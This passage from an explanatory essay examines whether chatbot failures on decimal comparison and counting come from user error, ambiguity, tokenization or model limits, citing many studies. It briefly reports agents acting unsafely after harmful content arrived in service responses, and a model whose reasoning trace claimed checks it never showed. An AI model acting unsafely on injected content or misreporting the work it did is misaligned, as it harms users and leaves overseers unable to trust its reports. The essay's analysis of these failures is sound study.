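The five kinds of prompt weren't equivalent either. One kind was deliberately vague or misleading, and its example asked for the capital of Switzerland while suggesting it was Geneva. The printed example of a step-by-step prompt included the answer, "The capital is Bern." Hallucination rates averaged 38.3% with the vague prompts and 18.1% with the step-by-step ones. This is decent evidence that misleading prompts increase hallucination, but a high Prompt Sensitivity score could just as easily come from differences in information as from differences in wording.

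### Reading the cause off a transcript

Both approaches require many new replies. It takes less work to have a person or another model read the failed exchange and name the error. In *Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) collected 21,702 model answers, 8,026 of them with errors. Annotators saw the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and gave each error the most relevant of 15 labels. The team then trained a small model to assign the labels. It matched the human labels 83.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for GPT-4.

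The annotators also agreed closely with one another, with a kappa of 0.832. This shows that they applied the labels consistently, but it doesn't show that the labels identify causes. The claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 could count as "Hallucination", which covers content at odds with real-world facts, but it could equally count as one of the "Incorrect Answers" to objective questions or as a "Result Error" in mathematics. No label covers an ambiguous prompt, so an annotator who thought the user had been unclear would have to pick "Others" or a label that faults the answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method also doesn't handle several kinds of error in one answer.

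Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, make a more basic objection: someone who reads a finished transcript can't distinguish what caused the failure from what happened alongside it. In their analysis of an agent-safety dataset, 84.9% of the runs in which harmful content had led an agent to act unsafely were ones where the content arrived in a response from a service. But 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the content that way, so the high share among unsafe runs doesn't show that service responses are especially dangerous.

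The same mistake is easy to make with prompts. Someone who finds that most of the failed conversations in a log began with short prompts may blame the short prompts without checking whether most of the successful ones began that way too.

### Changing one part at a time

Finding the cause of a failure requires changing one thing and running the task again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that does this for agents. It resamples one step in a failed run, continues from there, and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts.

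Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a similar approach for a food-delivery platform's customer-service agent. They consider five possible sources of a failure:

- the model's own behaviour
- the prompt or a "Skill", which here means a written procedure for the agent and has nothing to do with the user's skill
- the tools and the software that connects them to the model
- the judge that marked the conversation as a failure
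- the infrastructure, for example a request that timed out

When possible, reviewers rerun the case and vary the model, the instructions and the tools independently. If they still can't isolate the cause, they keep the label "multi-cause" or "unknown".

In one of their examples, a tool reported only that an order was "not picked up", but the agent told the customer, without evidence, that the food was still being prepared. If another model with the same instructions and tool output doesn't make this claim, that suggests the first model is at fault. If several models make the claim until someone rewrites the instructions, the instructions are the more likely cause. If either switching models or rewriting the instructions is enough to prevent the error, both the model and the instructions contributed, and a single label would be misleading.

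Jiang and colleagues need to know the cause of each failure because they retrain the model on its own mistakes. If they included failures caused by a broken tool, the model might learn to work around the tool when someone should have repaired it. After five rounds of retraining, the rate of confirmed bad conversations in their simulated tests fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. That is encouraging for the process as a whole, but it doesn't show that the attributions were right, because the surrounding software also changed between versions and the team doesn't report how accurate the attributions were. User error isn't on their list of causes, perhaps because a customer-service agent is supposed to cope with unclear customers.

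Replays can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from simulated tasks in which tools sometimes failed at random, restored them and compared what happened next with the original run. The saved states passed an exact check, but the continuation differed from the original in nine of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the current position in the random number sequence, and all 24 continuations matched once the researchers saved that too.

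The restored copies had agreed with one another in every case, so only a comparison with the original run could reveal the fault. It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. A fixed program chose the steps in this experiment, with no language model involved, and the final grade never changed. But the same precaution applies to chatbots. When a new prompt succeeds, running the old one again helps show whether the new wording made the difference, because the old prompt might now succeed too.

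### A checklist for a wrong answer

Chatbot users can change one thing at a time, even though they can't restore a saved state. Each attempt should start in a new conversation because models tend to rely on their own earlier mistakes. The order of the checks matters because an early result can make later ones unnecessary.

1. **Check the scoring.** Work out the answer independently and read the whole reply, not just the final number. If the reply is acceptable or the answer key is wrong, there is no model error to explain.
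2. **State the intended meaning.** Add whatever a colleague might have had to ask about, such as "as decimal numbers". If the error remains, missing information probably isn't the main cause.
3. **Reword the question.** Use about ten paraphrases that add nothing, or 20 for a two-way question, and compare the success rate with guessing.
4. **Resample the original.** Repeat the first prompt unchanged, about as many times. If it succeeds as often as the paraphrases do, the wording made no difference.
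5. **Change the mode or the tool.** Turn on reasoning, let the model run code, or try the same model in another product. If only the product changes and the error disappears, suspect the product. If the model succeeds only with a calculator, it probably can't do that kind of sum reliably without one.
6. **Check the sources.** Look up any citation, and give the model the relevant document if there is one. A reference that doesn't exist is a fabrication. If the reference exists and contains the same mistake, the model repeated a bad source.

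Anyone about to rely on a citation should skip to the last step, because rewording the question cannot show that the cited paper exists.

Steps 2 to 4 are most useful together. Neutral paraphrases show how much rewording changes the answers when it adds no information, a comparison that the users in TechNode's report lacked. The figures below are invented and assume a question with two possible answers.

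| Original, repeated | Neutral paraphrases | Meaning stated | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 19 of 20 | The added information helped |
| 4 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | Recoverable error that most changes of wording fix |
| 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 | Guessing |
| 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Stable wrong rule, or a wrong answer key |

None of these results proves user error. The paraphrases in the second row mean the same as the original, so the original already contained everything the model needed. When such a paraphrase succeeds, that is evidence against user error, although people usually present it as evidence of user error.

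The first row is the strongest evidence for blaming the user, but it shows only that the extra words helped the model. It doesn't show that a competent reader would have needed them, or that the user could have known this model would need them.

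## Comparing 9.11 and 9.9

User error doesn't seem to fully explain why models get the decimal comparison wrong. Adding words to the question did help ChatGPT and Kimi in 2024, which suggests the user's wording was at fault, but the same mistake has since appeared in an algebra problem that has only one reading. In one small model, the mistake also depended on the prompt's layout, even though the question stayed the same.

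### From a singing contest to a standard test

The episode of the singing contest that started the argument aired on July 13, 2024. According to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Talent Show Exposes Stupidity of AI — and Some Humans*, most AI models and "a surprisingly large number of people" picked 13.11% as the higher vote share. The comparison went viral as 9.9 against 9.11 after Bill Yuchen Lin, a researcher at the Allen Institute, and Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, posted about it on X. Chen reported that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral AI all gave 9.11 as the larger number.

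Goodside said he wanted to help fix such failures, not to belittle the models. He thought "any reduction in frequency is also a delayed increase in severity", because the models had become so good at arithmetic that their remaining errors shocked people.

The error faded unevenly. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why 9.11 is larger than 9.9......incredible*, one user found that GPT-4o answered correctly on August 20, but later posters still got the wrong answer. By July 2025, every model that Zhu tested got the plain question right. In a poll by Opper, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 both chose 9.9. Another Opper poll, *「9.8は9.11より小さい」は正しいですか?*, asked GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 a similar question in Japanese about 9.8 and 9.11, and all four answered correctly. Each model answered only once, so these polls don't show how often any of them would fail.

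Success on such a famous pair is weak evidence that a model can compare decimals in general. Wu Yiquan, a computer scientist whom Chen interviewed, warned in 2024 that models may do well on maths tests because their training data contains similar questions. Longer decimals are still a problem. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) measured how many digits numbers could have before a model's accuracy fell below 90%. On decimal comparison, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 fell below 90% at much shorter lengths than Claude Opus 4.6.

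### An equation that GPT-5 got wrong

In the forum thread *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, users discussed the equation 5.9 = x + 5.11. The answer is 0.79. One user sent it 50 times to each of four versions of GPT-5:

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| gpt-5-chat-latest (no reasoning mode) | 4 of 50 |
| gpt-5, minimal reasoning | 47 of 50 |
| gpt-5-mini, minimal reasoning | 50 of 50 |
| gpt-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 50 of 50 |

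The reported failure was real, but it occurred mostly in the chat version. Even that version answered correctly about 45% of the time when the prompt was on one line, compared with about 10% when the same text was split across three. Another user found that the model got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong but 5.90 − 5.11 right.

*GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem*, a post on the United Nations University website, describes a similar error in Microsoft 365. GPT-5 answered −0.21 when asked to solve 10.9 = x + 10.11 in "Work" mode. In "Web" mode, it wrote and ran a Python program and correctly answered 0.79.

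The wrong answer is 1 too low. You can get it by subtracting 10.90 from 10.11, forgetting the borrowed 1, and putting a minus sign in front. The model may therefore have lined up the decimals correctly but treated 10.11 as the larger number, though one answer isn't enough to establish that.

UNU suspects that Work mode sent the problem to a less capable model. This fits the forum user's counts, but it can't be confirmed from the post, and access to Python could also explain the difference. In a second experiment, GPT-5 answered correctly, GPT-4o then answered −0.21 in the same conversation, and GPT-5 gave that same wrong answer when it was switched back in. The post concludes that GPT-4o's mistake led GPT-5 to the wrong answer. This is plausible, since models often rely on earlier wrong answers, but GPT-5 could also have changed its answer by chance.

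### Is the question ambiguous?

Besides software versions and Bible verses, Zhu gives the numbered sections of a book as a setting in which 9.11 comes after 9.9. Dates work the same way in the American style, where 9/11 is two days after 9/9. Zhu also mistakenly lists the Dewey Decimal System. Dewey numbers are decimals, so a library shelves 595.11 before 595.9.

In all the valid examples, 9.11 comes later than 9.9, which isn't quite the same as being bigger. People ask which version is newer or which date comes first, and they don't usually call one Bible verse bigger than another. "Which number is larger?" hardly suggests any of these readings. "Which is bigger?" suggests them a little more, but a competent colleague would still say 9.9 without asking what you meant. They might add that version numbers work differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro did that in the Japanese poll, and in Opper's English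 poll, Claude Fable 5 mentioned version numbers as a common source of the mistake.

Ambiguity also can't explain some of the failures. The original dispute was about shares of a vote. Neither a vote share nor a number in an equation can be a software release or a Bible verse, so if models failed only because they misinterpreted the kind of number, they should have gotten both cases right.

Context does not always lead a model to the right reading, either. When Zhu asked "which version is bigger: 9.9 or 9.11", Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 9.9 and gave a mathematical explanation. The word "version" supplied the missing context, but the model answered the question about decimals instead. Zhu attributes this to companies fixing the decimal question by making models lean towards maths. This may be right, but two prompts are little evidence for it.

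### What adding "as decimal numbers" would show

Suppose a model says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, but changes its answer when the user adds "as decimal numbers". The phrase supplied missing information only if the model had been treating the numbers as something other than decimals.

Sometimes the first reply suggests that the model correctly read the numbers as decimals. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) quotes an answer from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. The model begins by explaining how to compare "decimal numbers" and finds that the whole-number parts are equal. It then applies the wrong rule, reasoning that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. A still smaller model in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) compared 8.11 and 8.9 correctly because it first rewrote 8.9 as 8.90. A model's written reasoning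 isn't always a faithful record of how it reached its answer, but it would be odd to blame missing context when the reply already states that the numbers are decimals.

The phrase "as decimal numbers" could also help by leading the model to write out the decimal places, or simply by changing the prompt. In TechNode's report, the users clarified their question after a wrong answer. If they did so in the same conversation, they also hinted that the first answer was wrong, and there was only one other number to choose. A better test would use new conversations and compare "as decimal numbers" with a phrase that adds nothing about the numbers, such as "I'm curious". If only "as decimal numbers" helps, the information it adds probably mattered.

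Some evidence suggests that naming the type of number reduces the problem without removing it. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate how similar pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999 were. They compared the ratings with numerical distance on a logarithmic scale and with edit distance, the number of characters you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. By edit distance, 100 and 200 are close because only one digit differs.

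Edit distance alone explained about 21% of the variation in the ratings. This fell to about 16% when the prompt labelled the numbers as integers and rose to about 31% when it labelled them as text. So the models still responded partly to how the digits looked, even when the prompt labelled the numbers as integers. Marjieh and colleagues tested similarity ratings, not decimal comparisons, but their result is a reason to doubt that a clarifying phrase would always be enough.

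### Tokens, digits and Bible verses

The most common explanation for the error is tokenization. A model typically receives 9.11 as three tokens, "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9". The first two tokens match, so the comparison depends on the third, and 11 is a larger whole number than 9. Zhang reported an early version of this explanation in July 2024, and Ni still gives it in 2026.

The tokenization account describes the mistake well but doesn't explain why a model makes it. Someone reading 9.11 can also see an 11 after the point, but knows that it stands for eleven hundredths. A model could learn the same rule, and most now seem to have done so. Ni's evidence for the account is that different model families do well on different number tasks, but those families also differ in training data, size and much else.

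Another explanation concerns how models store numbers. Levy and Geva (2024) noticed in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that wrong sums tend to be off in one digit. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. If it stored 833 as a position on a number line, we would expect a small disturbance to lead to a nearby number.

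They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read numbers from the internal activity of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The probes treated each digit t as a point on a circle, like an hour on a ten-hour clock:

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

Probes that read one digit at a time recovered the complete number 91 to 92% of the time, compared with less than 1% for probes that tried to read the whole value at once. Llama 3 has a single token for every number from 0 to 999, while Mistral splits numbers into single digits, so storing numbers digit by digit doesn't depend on one kind of tokenization.

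To test whether Llama uses these digits, Levy and Geva moved one of them halfway around its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in only 10 to 15% of cases, though it came close in about half. That is far better than chance, but Llama may also represent numbers in other ways.

Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers and left fractions to later work. Even if their finding extends to decimals, it doesn't predict the mistake. Comparing 9.11 and 9.9 digit by digit from the left gives the right answer, because the first digit after the decimal point is smaller in 9.11 than in 9.9. To make the error, the model must also treat .11 as eleven.

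A model may also encode the right comparison but fail to use it. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven small open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered 50 to 70% of them correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Yet a probe that read their internal activity identified the larger number more than 90% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B answered 55% correctly, while the probe reached 95%. This is a gap between competence and performance, or at least between what a model encodes and what it outputs.

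The questions mixed two notations, and the same models made no errors when both numbers were in the same one, so the result doesn't carry over directly to 9.11 and 9.9. One detail may still be relevant. Yuchi and colleagues also trained probes to estimate the size of each number separately. These estimates were useless for comparing two numbers when

|log₂(a/b)| < 0.2

which means that the larger was less than about 15% bigger than the smaller. For 9.9 and 9.11 the value is 0.12. A rough sense of size probably wouldn't be enough to tell them apart, so a model would have to rely on the digits, where it can go wrong.

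The last explanation is interference from other uses of the same digits. In October 2024 the research group Transluce released Monitor, a tool for inspecting and adjusting the activity of individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. According to Sandoval's *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025), Monitor showed that the decimal question activated neurons linked to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. Turning those neurons down reduced the error rate by 21%.

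This evidence is more direct than the evidence for the other explanations, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the error became less common. But most of the errors remained. The September 11 association also can't explain errors in comparing 13.11 and 13.8, since there is no thirteenth month, although an association with Bible verses could, since many are numbered 13:11.

Interference resembles the ambiguity argument, but it attributes the error to the model rather than the user. A person who sees 9.11 may well think of the September 11 attacks and still compare the decimals correctly. If that association changes a model's answer, the model has failed to ignore something irrelevant, and the user hasn't left anything out.

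### An error that depends on layout

Sandoval asked Llama 3.1 8B "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in three layouts. The question-and-answer layout put "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it. The plain layout added only "Answer:" after the question. The third used the model's official chat template. The model was wrong every time in the question-and-answer layout and right every time in the plain one.

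Both layouts contain the same digits, split into the same tokens, but the error appears in only one. Tokenization therefore can't explain the error by itself. It may still contribute, since a model that never received 11 as one unit might not make this mistake in any layout. But something about the layout must determine whether the split leads to a wrong answer.

To find where the model's processing of the layouts diverges, Sandoval transplanted parts of one run into another. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a part that processes each token separately. Sandoval recorded the attention output at layer 10 while the model processed the plain layout and inserted it into a run with the question-and-answer layout. The model then answered correctly. The reverse transplant made it fail in the plain layout. Transplants at layers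 9 and 11 didn't fix the error, and replacing the output of whole layers produced gibberish.

Sandoval also tried other pairs of numbers:

| Pair | Plain layout | Question-and-answer layout | Fixed by the transplant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Right | Wrong | Yes |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Right | No error to fix |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Right | No error to fix |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Right | No error to fix |
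| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | No |

These results are another problem for the tokenization account. The model should split 8.12 the same way as 9.11, and 12 is larger than 7, yet it got that pair right in both layouts. The two pairs it got wrong both contain .11, so some association with those digits may be interfering, but five pairs are too few to tell.

### Problems with the layout study

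The experiment has serious weaknesses. Sandoval ran the main prompts 1,000 times each and reports a 95% confidence interval of 99.7 to 100% for the repair. But all the runs used a temperature of 0, so apart from small technical variations they repeat the same result, and a thousand of them provide little more information than one. The confidence interval also doesn't show how well the repair would work on another question. Testing a hundred different pairs of numbers once each would have been much more informative.

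The claim that the repair generalizes is also wrong by the paper's own figures. Sandoval writes that the error appears in 80% of the tested pairs and that the transplant fixes it every time. The table shows the error in two of the five pairs, or 40%, and a repair in only one.

Other figures conflict. The error rate for the chat template is 100% in the introduction and 95% in the description of the experiment. One appendix presents the question-and-answer layout as the one that works, although it fails every time in the main results. This is probably a slip, since a later list of the prompts agrees with the main results. Another appendix gives error rates such as 95%, 85% and 5% for models that answered the question ten times, but ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%.

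The explanation of how the repair works is the paper's least convincing part. Attention in each layer is divided among 32 components called heads. Sandoval states in the introduction that the repair needs all 32, but later concludes that any eight even-numbered heads are enough and that odd-numbered ones never work. Sandoval describes testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, 50 times each, which would take about 6.6 million runs. The reported computing time is four to five hours in total, with one prompt processed at a time. Finishing in that time would require more than 360 runs a second.

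Sandoval also tries to identify the layer at which the model settles on the right answer by tracking the probability of "9", the first token of "9.8". But "9.11" starts with the same token, so a rise in that probability can't show which number the model will output.

The finding that layout matters is easier to accept than the explanation for it. Anyone can check the finding with a few prompts, and the GPT-5 user who changed only the line breaks saw a similar effect in a different model. That finding is enough for the argument about tokenization. The repair at layer 10 is an interesting result, but it covers only one pair of numbers, and someone else should try to reproduce it. The claim about even and odd heads needs much better evidence.

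### What kind of error it is

Both Ni and *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* call the decimal error a hallucination. That is right under the broad definition, but the error is a poor example of fabrication. The model picks one of two numbers that the user supplied, and its reasoning misapplies a real rule. "11 is greater than 8" is true, and comparing the parts after the point as whole numbers is the correct method for software versions. Looking up facts wouldn't correct the error, but writing 9.9 as 9.90 or running a line of code probably would.

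The cause can also differ between models. For gpt-5-chat-latest, the equation was a recoverable error, since changing the line breaks raised its success rate from about 10% to 45%. Those successes are unlikely to be luck, because the model wasn't choosing between two given answers. Llama's error on 9.8 and 9.11 also looks recoverable, though one correct answer to a question with two options is weaker evidence. Qwen2.5-7B may have had a capability gap, but one reply isn't enough to tell. In Microsoft 365, the product may have selected the wrong model or failed to give it a tool.

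User error is the hardest classification to support. A schoolchild could answer the question, and a reasonable person wouldn't think of the changes that fixed it. Chatbot users can't edit the hidden template around their message, and they have no reason to expect a line break to affect subtraction. They could write 5.90 instead of 5.9, but people who know that this helps have usually worked out the answer already. User error does fit the case of someone who wanted to know which software version was newer but typed only "9.9 or 9.11, which is bigger?"

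## Counting letters and items

Counting shows the limits of a model's ability more clearly than comparing two decimals, because researchers can lengthen the task one item at a time. The best-known version is counting the r's in "strawberry". On April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that ChatGPT could do this "at long last", but TechRadar (2026) reported that it failed when users switched to "cranberry". In June, Yank-Jacobs noted in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (2026) that Google's AI Overview still suggested there are P's in "Google".

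### Why letters are hard to count

The usual explanation, given in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), is that a model receives "strawberry" as a few tokens and never as a row of letters. But the tokens still determine the answer. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the number of times a letter appears in a word is the sum of its appearances in the word's tokens:

count(word) = count(token 1) + … + count(token n)

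If a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", the tokens contain 0, 1 and 2 r's, for a total of 3. A model could in principle learn the letter counts for every token in its vocabulary and add them up.

Models don't automatically learn which letters are in their tokens. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) used models with about 7 billion parameters because smaller ones, such as those with 3 billion, couldn't spell out single tokens accurately enough. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), several small models counted letters about as accurately as random guessing (33%). Gemma and Qwen models usually answered "1".

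*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that tokens matter. It tested eight open models on English words and random strings of the same lengths. Random strings break into smaller tokens, with about 1.9 characters each compared with 3.2 for the words, so more of their letters are exposed. Only 25 of the 197 comparisons showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. If unfamiliar text were the problem, the random strings should have been harder.

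Tokens can't be the whole explanation, though. *CharBench* (2025) found that accuracy depended more on how often the letter occurs than on how the word splits into tokens. Models also miscount lists of whole words, which doesn't require looking inside a token. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to count the items in lists of three to 15. Qwen 2.5 32B got every list of ten common words right but only 5% of the lists of eleven. For lists of odd length, it often answered with a nearby even number, while Llama tended to undercount.

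When these models gave a wrong answer, a probe could read the right one from their internal activity 85 to 96% of the time, as was often possible with the number comparisons.

### What spelling the word out changes

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) studied how web page designs sway AI agents that shop online. To check that the models' reasoning setting made a difference, they first ran a letter-counting test. The models had to count the r's in "raspberry", the w's in "raspberry" (there are none), and particular letters in the invented words "waspbewwy", "laspbelly" and "baspbebbby". A model might have memorized an answer for "raspberry", but not for the invented words. Six models answered each question 100 times with reasoning and 100 times without, for 6,000 calls in total.

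Accuracy rose from 80.3% without reasoning to 99.3% with it. The last column below shows how often a model broke the word into letters in its visible answer even though reasoning was off.

| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on | Spelled out with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
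| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models that already spelled the word out had little or nothing to gain from reasoning. GPT-5.4 rarely spelled it out, and it miscounted the w's in "waspbewwy" all 100 times with reasoning off but counted them correctly all 100 times with reasoning on. Spelling helps because it puts the letters into the text, where the model can use them one at a time as it generates later tokens.

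Six models are too few to prove this, and nobody told GPT-5.4 to spell the word out with reasoning off. But it fits the advice in the OpenAI forum thread *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, where users suggested having the model split the word into characters or run a line of code that counts them.

GPT-5.4's failure on "waspbewwy" isn't a capability gap, although it looks like one if you test only one mode. It isn't user error either, because a person asked to count the w's doesn't need to be told to look at the letters.

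### Counting the same letter over and over

A short word is easy to work through on paper, but a long run of identical items is not. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models sequences such as "a, a, a" and asked how many times "a" occurred. They started with one item and added one at a time, with tools turned off.

They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. To find it, they take the record of n replies, try every possible cut k, and choose the one that maximizes

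ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the numbers of exact answers before and after the cut, and p₁ and p₂ are the corresponding success rates. p₁ must be above one half and p₂ below it, so an isolated early mistake doesn't set the limit.

Every model whose limit could be established eventually lost count. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy drops abruptly near the limit. Claude Fable 5 had a capacity of 317, and in repeated scans it was right at least 80% of the time at 313 items but no more than 20% at 345. Newer models aren't reliably better. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 618 and Claude Opus 5 only 179, a gap much larger than the 20 to 30% variation possible between two scans of the same model.

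The format of the sequence matters too. Claude Sonnet 5 counted up to 89 a's when they were separated by commas but only 19 when they were separated by section signs (§). For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same change made almost no difference (351 and 349). Across 16 models and 11 formats, the model accounted for 77% of the variation in capacity, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the format for 6%.

Suppose someone gives Claude Sonnet 5 a row of 50 a's separated by section signs and gets a wrong count. A friend uses commas instead, gets the right count and calls the first attempt user error, though few users could have predicted that the separator would matter. With 150 items, both formats would probably fail, because commas raise the number of items the model can count but don't remove the limit.

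Reasoning helped a lot with "waspbewwy", but it usually doesn't help here. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. However, seven models gained more than half their capacity, and two lost more than a third. Four DeepSeek models could count only 10 to 15 items without reasoning, but 70 or more with reasoning and a larger token budget.

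Dai and Fan argue that notes help only if the model can connect them to a place in the text. A model that writes "40 so far" can't find the fortieth "a" again, because every "a" looks the same. When the steps have names, the same models can follow many more of them. Claude Sonnet 5 could follow a chain of about 300 links from one word to another.

### What this implies for blaming the prompt

Dai and Fan report finding no prompt that raises counting capacity, but they admit that the evidence is narrow. Apart from comparing reasoning modes, they only tested adding 5,000 to 20,000 tokens of neutral text before the question, on one service. A different prompt, such as an instruction to work in marked groups of ten, might work better.

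A stronger argument against blaming the user is that the wording was the same at every length, and the models answered correctly up to their limits. Going from 50 items to 150 doesn't make a clear question unclear.

Code can count any number of items if it receives the original text. In a separate test, Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a sequence into a tool. Both copied accurately up to a little over 400 items and then began to drop or duplicate some. If a model has to retype the data, the program may correctly count a sequence that contains copying errors. Uploading a file that the program can read directly is safer. Someone who knows this and still asks a chatbot without tools to count a thousand identical marks has made a user error by choosing the wrong tool.

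### A correct tally and a wrong total

Halimeh and colleagues graded only the final answer in their "raspberry" test. They warn that reasoning traces "routinely" list the letters correctly while the model still gives a wrong total. This mismatch can't have happened often in their own experiment, since only 20 of the 3,000 answers with reasoning were wrong, and all 20 came from GPT-5.4-mini.

When it does happen, the error looks like a slip, as when a person counts to three and writes down two. It isn't a fabrication, because the trace contains the right letters and the right tally. But calling it a slip assumes that the model took its answer from the trace. Dai and Fan classified 697 traces that ended in a wrong count, and in 434 of them the answer didn't follow from the visible reasoning, so "slip" may be the wrong word for those cases too.

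Some traces come closer to fabrication. One model, asked to count 37 items, answered 36. Its trace included the claim "I've performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count" but showed no counting. The wrong number is an ordinary counting error, but the model may have invented the checks. This is hard to confirm because some companies show only a summary of the reasoning.

### Counting in pictures

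Images make it easier to distinguish miscounting from counting the wrong thing. In *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,586 images that each suggest a particular wrong answer. In one, six bottles sit in packaging printed with the number 24. Models answered a plain question about each image, then the same question with a cue such as "Ignore numbers written in the image".

| Model | Plain question | With the cue |
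|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.1% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 28.2% | 49.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.2% | 38.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.1% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.1% | 32.9% |

These scores are low partly because Zhang and colleagues kept an image only if three other leading models all got the plain question wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 84% on CountQA, a more ordinary set of photographs.

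The cue helped far more with some traps than with others:

| What suggests the wrong count | Average gain from the cue, in points |
|---|---|
| A reflection or picture repeats an object | 32.1 |
| A number is printed in the scene | 23.8 |
| Groups or parts invite counting in the wrong unit | 20.6 |
| A familiar object usually has a different number | 18.9 |
| Similar objects are mixed in | 10.8 |
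| Regular rows invite a shortcut | 5.5 |
| A dense or irregular scene invites an estimate | 1.7 |

For GPT-6 Astra, the right cue added 22.1 points, a general instruction to count carefully added 3.1, and a cue about the wrong trap added 1.7. Extra effort therefore doesn't explain the large gains. The model could often count correctly but had been counting the wrong things.

The plain question may have been at fault for some images. It isn't obvious whether a reflected apple counts, and changing "are there" to "are visible" raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy by 6.7 points. But reviewers had removed images they found ambiguous, and nobody asked to count six bottles would answer 24. Zhang and colleagues also tried questions that described a realistic purpose, such as giving each friend two CDs. These corrected only 12 to 33% of the failures, depending on the type of trap, though the added arithmetic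 may have hidden some improvement. Most of the blame therefore seems to lie with the models, even where a better prompt helped. To write such a prompt, the user would also have to know in advance which trap would mislead the model.

In dense scenes, however, telling a model to count each object instead of estimating barely helped, which suggests a capability gap. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Give the Model a Finger*, which measured how many dots in a picture nine models could count with at least 80% accuracy. Grok 4.20 could count three, while Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro could count about 150.

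The models could then put a numbered tag on each dot, much as a child points while counting. This usually didn't help, and it is of little use if a model can't place the tags accurately. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the dot pictures fell from 48% to 18%. Asking for step-by-step work raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 36% to 58% but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's from 52% to 22%.

### Telling a gap from a badly asked question

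The simplest check is to ask the same question about fewer items. If a model counts 20 items correctly and fails at 200, the question was clear and the model has reached a limit. A different format may shift that limit, and a program that reads the original data should remove it. Explaining more precisely what to count won't help much.

When the question is badly asked, by contrast, the model goes wrong even with only a few things to count, because it is counting something the user didn't mean. Naming the intended objects fixes the answer, but telling the model to "count carefully" doesn't. The same pattern appears when a model misreads a question that people find clear, as with the bottles, so the human-reader test is still needed to tell whether the user or the model is at fault.

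It is better to try several list lengths than one smaller example, because Qwen 2.5 32B counted ten common words perfectly but was nearly always wrong on eleven.

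## Tables and required formats

A single table can go wrong in several unrelated ways at once. Suppose a user pastes these invented notes about three shops into a chatbot:

> North, run by Ada, sold 410 units in May and 450 in June. Market, run by Ben, sold 380 in May. Harbour, run by Cleo, sold 520 in May and 560 in June.

The user asks for a table of each shop's manager and its sales in both months. This appears on the screen:

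```
| Shop | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| North | 520 | 450 |
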